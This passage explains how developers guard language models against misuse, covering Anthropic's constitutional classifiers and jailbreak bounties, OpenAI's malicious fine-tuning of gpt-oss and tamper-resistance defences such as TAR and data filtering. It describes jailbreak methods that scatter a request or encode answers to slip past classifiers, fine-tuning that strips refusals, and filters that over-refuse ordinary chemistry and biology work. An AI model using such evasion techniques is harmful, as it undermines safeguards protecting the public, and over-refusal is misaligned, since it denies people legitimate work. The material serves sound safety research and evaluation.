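To make the filter usable, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds, generated more varied training examples and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. They then tested a version for chemical weapons on 10,000 jailbreak attempts written by software. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that 86% of the attempts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the filter. The filter raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

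The rise in refusals is about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, too few to be statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The result is also for a filter that covers only one kind of weapon. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic, still far below the earlier 44%.

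The 4.4% success rate has a different weakness, because software wrote the attacks in advance and they could not adapt to refusals. Anthropic therefore invited the public to try to make a guarded Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons from 3 to 10 February 2025. It counted as participants only the 339 people who passed the first question, and estimated that they spent 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

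Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak and another with a borderline case. The company paid the four a total of $55,000. About 1% of participants got through, but this is a poor measure of safety because one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with everyone else.

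The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal might have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on its live service it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fixed the classifiers.

### Reading the question and the answer together

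*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that further testing exposed. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer, apparently innocent text, so the input classifier doesn't recognise it. In the other, the attacker gets Claude to disguise its answer. A coded answer can look harmless to an output classifier that never saw the request that set up the code.

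Both attacks exploited the separation between the two classifiers, so the researchers replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which checks the request and then keeps checking the answer in the context of that request. They needed no new training method, because the existing type of input classifier worked well in the new role.

Disguising an attack also makes the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right on a set of graduate-level science questions, but two of these attacks reduced that to 32% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

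Human testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the 2025 design, and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that, on more than five of eight questions, gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model would give. The rate per attempt fell by more than half, but with only two vulnerabilities found in the new system, the drop could be due to chance. If both systems were equally weak and every attempt equally likely to succeed, a difference at least this large in the new one's favour would occur about a quarter of the time. Better evidence for the change is that it removes a weakness people had exploited.

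### Cheap checks before expensive ones

The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the 2025 design because a larger model had to read every answer. To reduce this, the researchers put a small classifier in front of it. The small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to the large one, which makes the decision. The small classifier can be oversensitive without disrupting users, because the exchanges it flags are only checked again.

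The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the large one. If the large one costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost of the pair is:

1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43 units

Together with more efficient classifiers and software, this made the system use 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The first stage accounted for 77% of the remaining compute (0.33 of the 0.43 units), so the obvious next step was to replace it with something that needed less.

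The replacement was a linear probe. As Claude reads and writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers. The probe is a logistic regression, like the toy spam filter, but its inputs are these numbers instead of counts of links and phrases. Claude computes the numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one of Google's Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

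A probe's scores can jump sharply from one token to the next. The researchers therefore trained the probe on the average log-odds over 16 consecutive tokens, and the live system uses a similar running average. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +6, the average is about −3.4, or about a 3% probability of harm. Without averaging, the one high score could have cut off a harmless answer.

Probes and separate classifiers also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than combining two classifiers of the usual kind. In the final system the probe watches everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two log-odds:

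final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe scores an exchange 2 and the classifier scores it −4. The final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so with a threshold of zero the answer would go through even though the probe's score was positive.

### What the redesign achieved

The researchers compared the four designs on cost, refusals and weaknesses found:

| Design | Computation (2025 design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Ordinary traffic refused |
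|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest success is that the filter became cheaper to run. The final version needs about one twenty-ninth as much computation as the 2025 design, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

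Anthropic describes the final refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. The drop is only about a third when compared with the rebuilt 2025 design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

Red-teamers attacked the final version for an estimated 1,736 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. By the same rough calculation as before, a result this much better than the 2025 design's would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The test conditions had also changed, since Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions and was guarding a different Claude model. The bounty for the two-stage version gives reason for caution, because no participant found a universal jailbreak but experts outside the bounty did, with automated tools and a lot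 of effort.

Anthropic also used lessons from the first round to improve its bounty. It gave participants sample questions with the marking criteria and raised the top reward to $35,000. In 2024, participants had no reason to improve an answer once it was half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so the new scheme paid extra for answers that reached three quarters. It also moved money from narrow attacks to universal ones.

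### A million harmless requests

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 wrong refusals in a million harmless requests. The prototype's 44% would mean 440,000, and 1.74% would mean 17,400. If the 500 refusals were spread evenly, someone who sends Claude ten harmless requests a day would be wrongly refused about once every 200 days.

Refusals are probably not spread evenly across subjects, because a weapons filter is unlikely to block a question about a holiday or a spreadsheet. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests concern chemistry or biology, and all 500 refusals are among them. The refusal rate for those subjects is then 5%, and a chemistry student who sends ten such requests a day would be refused every other day on average. The refusal rate across all traffic can therefore be very low while the filter remains a nuisance to the people who most need a model that knows chemistry.

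### Wider filters for a more capable model

Anthropic accepted many more false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It calls the harmless requests it knowingly blocks a "safety margin". A wide margin means an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin for cybersecurity wider than for any earlier model. At launch, it blocked almost all biology requests, including ordinary questions about health. The system sends blocked requests to a less capable Claude model, so users usually still get some answer.

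In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Virology, toxicology and the design of molecules remained blocked, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biologists. According to the company, the original wide filter let everyone else get the model weeks or months earlier.

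Testers including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its release. They found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), in which the company also doubts that any model can currently resist every jailbreak. Later attacks have succeeded, including one that Amazon researchers reported in June 2026. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier that blocks the researchers' method in over 99% of cases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless programming work. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as Anthropic adapted the classifiers to new threats.

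Anthropic argued that the Amazon method added little danger, because weaker models could find the same software flaws. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company had also disputed a hacker's claim to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch. Such disagreements are hard to settle when people use "jailbreak" for everything from a minor slip to a complete failure.

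In July Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4 for jailbreaks that help with hacking. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 however clever it is, so the scale applies the idea of marginal risk to individual jailbreaks. Partial jailbreaks can now receive a serious score, as Willison had wanted. Anthropic also opened a standing bounty programme, so researchers no longer have to wait for a challenge before reporting a jailbreak.

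The work is unfinished. Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic kept a wide margin because the newer model is better at hacking. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safeguards could catch up.

### Why the filter does not travel with the weights

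Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, suspended the model for every user and restored access on 1 July with the new classifier in place. It could do this because it keeps its models on servers it controls or arranges, whereas no developer could do the same with a model people had downloaded.

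Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to trusted partners for defensive security work. The dangerous abilities are in the weights that both share, and the filters limit what the public can do with them. The filters work only where somebody runs them, and even a developer can fail to do so. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the filters were off for 11 months.

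The 2026 redesign tied the filter more closely to the model by using a probe on Claude's internal activations. But a probe is still an extra calculation, so anyone running a downloaded model can leave it out, like any other external classifier.

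## gpt-oss: a developer trains its own model for harm before release

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Because it could not put a filter like Anthropic's around copies running on other people's machines, before the release it trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at tasks useful for a biological attack or a cyberattack. It measured the result and kept the altered versions private. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this use of malicious fine-tuning as a safety test.

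### Why testing the finished model understates the risk

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker can change. Their own results show how much such a test can miss. On long questions about creating a biological threat, gpt-oss scored about 0% as released, because it refused to answer, but after further training it scored above the experts' level of roughly 20%.

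An attacker can also extend a model's abilities with more training or with tools such as a web browser. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to do this. But they can download a copy that someone else has altered.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training software, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. This attacker could train gpt-oss further but could not build an equally good model from scratch, probably more for lack of expertise than of computing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That excludes the cost of staff, data and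 failed experiments.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks dangerous abilities in three areas and sets a level called "High" in each. In biology, a model reaches High if it meaningfully helps novices create a known biological threat, compared with what they could do without it. OpenAI trained gpt-oss for harm in biology and cybersecurity. It left out the third area, AI self-improvement, because it thought the model was far from High there and a little more training would not change that.

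The researchers first trained the model until it almost never refused unsafe requests, with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology while it used a web browser, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing improved results on biological tests. They trained another version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are contest puzzles where the player breaks into a program or computer to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and blocked websites that gave away the answers.

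### Biology results

Most of the biology tests used harmless questions about skills that someone making a weapon would also need. OpenAI compared the altered model with human experts, its own closed model o3, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
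|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | Below | One point above | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below | Above all three |

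The 80% expert score for practical knowledge comes from taking the experts' most common answer to each question, whereas the 42% for published protocols is the median expert's score. On practical knowledge, an expert who did better than four-fifths of the others scored 63%, and every model in the comparison beat that. So the models outscored most individual experts on this test but scored lower than the experts did as a group. On published protocols, the models scored below the median expert.

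SecureBio ran four more tests. On average the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser, so an attacker could get much of it without OpenAI's specialised biology data. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data, but this seems to have made little difference.

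### Hacking results

The version trained for hacking scored slightly higher than the original on professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3. OpenAI also used a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers can safely try attacks. None of the models completed any of the five scenarios without hints, though OpenAI expected a security professional to complete them all.

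The training had fewer ways to improve the model than in biology. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals didn't help. Browsing hardly helped either, because the model didn't try it in 74% of cases and found useful information in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

An attacker can also let a model try repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated the effect with this formula:

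share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α measures how much new attempts differ from earlier ones. Attempts are independent when α is 1 and tend to fail for the same reasons when it is smaller. With p = 10%, 14 independent attempts are enough for a 75% chance of success, but with α = 0.5 it takes about 173. The researchers estimated from their results that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. Someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system, hundreds of failed attacks would probably attract attention.

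### The two comparisons behind the release

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could train gpt-oss to the High level, and whether publishing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area. The altered model's results supported this, since it was weaker on most tests than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. On the second question, OpenAI found that on most biology tests at least one existing open model came close to the altered gpt-oss.

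The two comparisons are likely to be wrong in opposite directions. OpenAI lacked the capacity to train the rival open models for harm too, so it compared an altered gpt-oss with unaltered rivals. The same training would probably have improved the rivals' scores, so OpenAI may have overstated what gpt-oss added. In the comparison with the High level, any ability that OpenAI failed to bring out makes gpt-oss look safer than it is. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the material OpenAI had filtered out.

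The second comparison also depended on timing. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the study, and OpenAI relied on their results when it concluded that gpt-oss would add little risk. If OpenAI had released the same model before those two came out, the added risk would have been larger.

### What the outside reviewers changed

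OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to criticise its method: SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models) and Daniel Kang (who studies AI agents that exploit software flaws). They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as urgent. It added training on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and created the test with unpublished protocols, whose answers a model could not have seen online. It also updated a virology test and reported refusals separately from wrong answers.

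OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations:

- giving the model several attempts at every test and keeping the best, which OpenAI expected to add little
- measuring how well an open model could fill in the answers that closed models refuse to give, which OpenAI thought would reveal little because closed models rarely refuse the harmless test questions
- dropping ProtocolQA, the test with published protocols, from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly

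If OpenAI had dropped ProtocolQA, a finding that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 would have been much less reassuring. METR (2025) points out that ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. The new test with unpublished protocols later gave OpenAI a second reason to place o3 below High, since o3 scored below the experts on that too.

METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations and considered six of them urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI fully carried out five of the six and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them, so outsiders cannot check how close the altered gpt-oss came to them.

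The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The review also did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights, which might unintentionally make the model more dangerous. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. It removed one reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but says it did not change its conclusions.

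### A public contest after the release

On the day of the release, OpenAI also invited the public to look for new weaknesses in gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Infosecurity Magazine reported a prize fund of $500,000. Entrants had 21 days to compete for ten prizes of $50,000 each, according to Turkmenportal.

The contest attracted more than 5,900 participants, and the organisers ranked over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a German research centre. A team led by an MCML member finished in the top 20 with a study of safeguards that depend on the model reasoning about its own rules.

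Participants in the contest looked for flaws in the smaller model, whereas OpenAI had used its own study to estimate how dangerous someone could make the larger one. OpenAI could use the contest's findings to improve later models.

### How small increases add up

If developers compare each release only with the best existing open model, a series of small increases can take open models past a known danger level. Suppose a score of 60 on a test of dangerous ability marks a serious threat, and the best open model scores 41. Developers publish a new model only if it scores no more than 4 points above the best open model.

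| Release | Score | Rise over the previous best | Total rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 49 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 53 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 57 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 61 | 4 | 20 |

Every release passes, but the fifth takes open models past the danger level. In practice, the developers might not notice each increase. Some of OpenAI's tests had margins of error several points wide, so a 4-point rise could look like no rise.

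Releasing a model can help other developers build the next one, even if withholding it would protect hardly anyone because a nearly equal model is already available. A comparison of scores on release day leaves out this later effect. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models in the last phase of training its own open-weight model, Inkling. One of those models was Kimi K2.5, a successor to the Kimi K2 in OpenAI's comparison.

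OpenAI's stronger defence is that it also applied an absolute threshold, which required it to be satisfied that gpt-oss could not reach High. In the example, an absolute limit of 60 would block the fifth release however little it added. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk for this reason, and warn that a series of releases could gradually push open models to dangerous levels.

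This answers the objection only if the threshold stays fixed, and METR complains that outsiders can't tell whether it does. One company's limit also doesn't bind the others. If a competitor publishes the model that scores 61, a developer with a limit of 60 has to withhold an equally capable model, even though releasing it would add almost nothing to what is already available. The developer will then be under pressure to abandon its limit.

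Tse and colleagues also propose absolute limits, with stricter triggers for open-weight models because the developer cannot add protections after release. In the example, the fourth release would already fail a limit of 55. The stricter limit leaves a margin for abilities the testers missed, but it also means losing the benefits of some models that would have been safe to publish.

### Tests since gpt-oss

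Besides gpt-oss, Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release. Then, in July 2026, Thinking Machines reported such a test of Inkling and a smaller version. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes fine-tuning meant to bring out the models' worst-case abilities, alongside internal tests and reviews by four outside organisations. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, has tested its later K3 models for hacking ability.

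Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models, and concluded that this was unlikely. The company says it is "important but not sufficient" to find that a model does not advance dangerous abilities. It also considered whether features such as Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, could make harmful abilities easier to use. Wallace and colleagues had relied on test scores alone and listed ease of fine-tuning among the things they had not measured.

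Outside reviewers also test closed models with their safeguards removed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of an OpenAI model, including one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found that an early version with only its external filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI supplied a corrected version before release. With an open-weight model, the developer would also need to test how easily someone could undo that correction.

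The models in OpenAI's 2025 comparison are now far behind the best open-weight models. Kimi K2 has had several successors. In August 2026, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* put Z.AI's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released long after o3. A developer who repeated the comparison with other open models today could publish a model much more capable than o3 and still find that it added little risk.

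## Safeguards built into the weights and the tests that broke them

OpenAI's study measured how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss. Other researchers have tried to build models that are harder to change in this way. Tamper resistance is the effort someone with the weights needs to undo a safeguard, and researchers usually measure it in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the attacker adjusts the weights slightly using a batch of examples. A handful of steps can undo ordinary refusal training. Researchers have reported much better results from training models against simulated tampering and from filtering dangerous material out of the training data. Outside testers soon broke the best-known model trained against tampering. Filtering has held up better, but it works against only some kinds of misuse.

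### TAR: training against a simulated attacker

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Mądry and colleagues had used adversarial training to protect classifiers from altered inputs, and TAR applies it to attacks that alter the weights.

The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as one that scrambles its processing of weapons-related biology. The developer then fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how well the tampered copy handles the dangerous subject. Next, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Tamirisa and colleagues repeated this 750 times, aiming for:

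min over θ of a × E[ T(attack(θ)) ] + b × R(θ)

θ stands for the weights the developer will publish, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. T is a loss that is small when the tampered model still does badly on dangerous material, and E averages it over the simulated attacks. R is a loss that is small when the untampered model predicts ordinary text well and its internal numbers stay close to what they were before this training. The constants a and b set how much each part counts. Without R, the developer could fill the model with random numbers, which would make it resist tampering but also make it useless.

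The choice of T mattered a great deal. The researchers chose to reward uncertainty, so that the tampered copy spreads its probability as evenly as it can over possible next words in dangerous text. This held the simulated attacker back for the whole run. They had first tried making the attacker's own training loss as high as possible, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps, after which the attack recovered.

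Calculating the adjustment exactly would mean working out how the result of 64 training steps depends on the starting weights, which would take a great deal of computation. TAR instead treats the attacker's change as a fixed amount added to the weights, even though different starting weights would lead to a different change.

### What TAR achieved in its makers' tests

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They tested it with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. Guessing scores 25%. The scores after tampering are averages over as many as 26 fine-tuning attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default:

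| Subject | No defence | TAR, before tampering | TAR, after tampering | Best rival defence, after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

The safeguard also reduced the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions outside the restricted subject, by 10.6 percentage points on average and by 12.6 points in the biology version.

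TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model. The researchers also reported that some attacks succeeded, especially kinds that differed from those used in TAR's training. They had not tried to defend against attackers who only reword their requests.

### Small changes that undid it

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the attacks on the biology version of TAR. In the original results, two had achieved nothing and the third had raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The best run of every attack scored over 60%, close to the undefended model. The published scores fell within the range of the five runs, so Tamirisa and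 colleagues had reported real results that happened to favour the defence.

The same thing happened with RepNoise, a defence that tries to turn a model's internal representation of harmful material into noise. Its makers had always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, the worst of five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one in two of the three settings. Both defences also did worse when the testers used a standard training program instead of the makers' own.

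Even how testers asked the questions could change the result. An early version of TAR scored no better than guessing when testers looked only at which answer letter it ranked highest. When they put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored over 45%. A later version no longer had this weakness but had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues also found that TAR seemed to work by making the attacker's first training steps so unstable that they damaged the model. An attack that avoided this instability reliably recovered most of the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had abandoned their first choice of loss because it hindered only the early steps, but its replacement appears to have kept some of that weakness.

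In the most revealing test, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on harmless text that it was meant to remember, and it regained most of its weapons-related score. The text contained nothing about biological weapons, so it couldn't have taught the model the facts behind that score. TAR must have left those facts in the weights and only made them hard to reach.

Averages made TAR look stronger than it was. In the version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined, 20 of the 28 attacks were variations of one method on one dataset, and only two were of the most effective kind. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's score at 27% and two raise it to 65%. The average is about 30%, which looks like a success, but a real attacker would choose one of the two stronger attacks. TAR's formula has a similar limitation because it averages over simulated attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues had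 trained against the worst attack they could find.

That version of the paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. The current one claims hundreds.

### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

TAR leaves the facts in the weights, but a developer can try to keep the model from learning them in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford did this by removing documents related to biological threats from the training data.

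The filter has two stages, because checking every document closely would take too much computation. The first is a simple word search, using a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms stays in, and about 92% of documents passed this way. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it rates as too closely related to biological threats, so an article that merely mentions pathogens can stay in. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

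O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document that the word search had caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. For another model, they used the classifier in the final phase, which reduced the share of documents removed there from 9.4% to 5%.

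Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge. The filtered models scored about the same as guessing on threat-related questions that required them to rate each possible answer separately. The researchers then attacked their own models with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, and the scores stayed low. They reported that this resistance was more than ten times that of the best defences developers add after training.

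Filtered models also passed the kind of test that revealed TAR's weakness. Fine-tuning them on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not raise their scores on threat-related questions. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that fine-tunes a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful subjects.

The researchers also added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to make the dangerous facts even harder to learn. This gave no clear benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the false documents still taught them how biologists write, which helped them guess.

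### When the user supplies the missing facts

Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstract, so the two defences complement each other. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

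How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs from the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the right paper may gain little from having a model read it back. But a model with a search tool could find the paper for them. Human experts search their own subject better than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, which would leave a filtered model at a disadvantage even online. They knew of no test of this in large models.

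The experiment also used models that were small and weak by current standards, and its questions measured factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out laboratory work. The 10,000-step figure comes from the people who built the defence. Casper and colleagues observe that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while outside testers had found no defence added after training that lasted beyond several hundred. Outsiders should test filtering too before anyone relies on it.

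### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

Filtering the training data apparently made little difference to gpt-oss, and nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly why. Casper and colleagues note that developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to remove it, so the filtering cannot be compared directly with that in Deep Ignorance.

Part of the explanation may be the browser that OpenAI gave the altered model in its biology tests. A model can get around a filter by looking up the missing information, just as it can when the answer is in its prompt. Model size may matter too. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many weights as the models in Deep Ignorance, and larger models need fewer examples to learn something. They may piece together a missing fact from related material that a filter let through. OpenAI also tested skills such as finding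 mistakes in laboratory protocols, which depend on general biology that no developer would want to remove.

Filtering seems to work best on precise facts that appear in few documents. A model can't work out an obscure property of a virus from ordinary conversation, so removing the relevant papers leaves a gap in its knowledge. Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour, because a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, and it can pick up both habits almost anywhere. It may also have to recognise abuse in order to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues use this distinction between facts and behaviour to explain why other researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes ended up with models that were easier to attack.

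Programming is hard to filter because the knowledge needed to attack software is closely tied to the knowledge needed to write and defend it. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can separate the two. They also report that filtering has worked for broad scientific fields but not for some narrow topics within them. A model may still learn a filtered topic from closely related material.

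### TamperBench: one test for many defences

Researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering, usually testing them with their own choice of attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put many of these defences through the same test. In this University of Waterloo study, all 21 open-weight models lost their built-in safeguards.

TamperBench uses nine kinds of attack. Most fine-tune a model on harmful examples. Others use harmless examples, as a company might when adapting a model to its own work, and one alters the model's internal calculations while it runs. For each model and attack, software tries 40 combinations of settings and keeps the most damaging, so developers can't make a defence look strong by choosing a badly configured attack.

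A grading model scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The researchers also test the attacked model's general knowledge, and they discard any attack that lowers its score by more than a tenth, for example from 50% to below 45%. Without this limit, the most damaging attack on one model, Qwen3-8B, reduced its general-knowledge score from 59% to 18%. The altered model no longer refused requests, but its answers would have been much less useful.

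Within the limit, at least one attack raised the harm score of every model above 0.74. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had specially defended. Two of them did somewhat better than the rest:

| Version of Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | Harm score after the worst attack | General knowledge before any attack |
|---|---|---|
| No special defence | 0.88 | 45% |
| CRL, a development of circuit breaking | 0.87 | 45% |
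| TAR | 0.76 | 18% |

TAR ranked first on safety but cut the model's general knowledge score by more than half. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and the rest from answers in the wrong format. An attacker would have no reason to start with this version when the ordinary Llama is free and far more capable. CRL gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks, though it reduced the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

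Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models. TAR again did best among those that left the model usable, but it lowered the average harm score after malicious attacks only from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. With four defences, including CRL, harm scores on the two chat models were within 0.04 of those with no defence. The remaining two defences reduced general knowledge scores on the Llama models to between 7% and 9%, but the average harm score was still at least 0.70.

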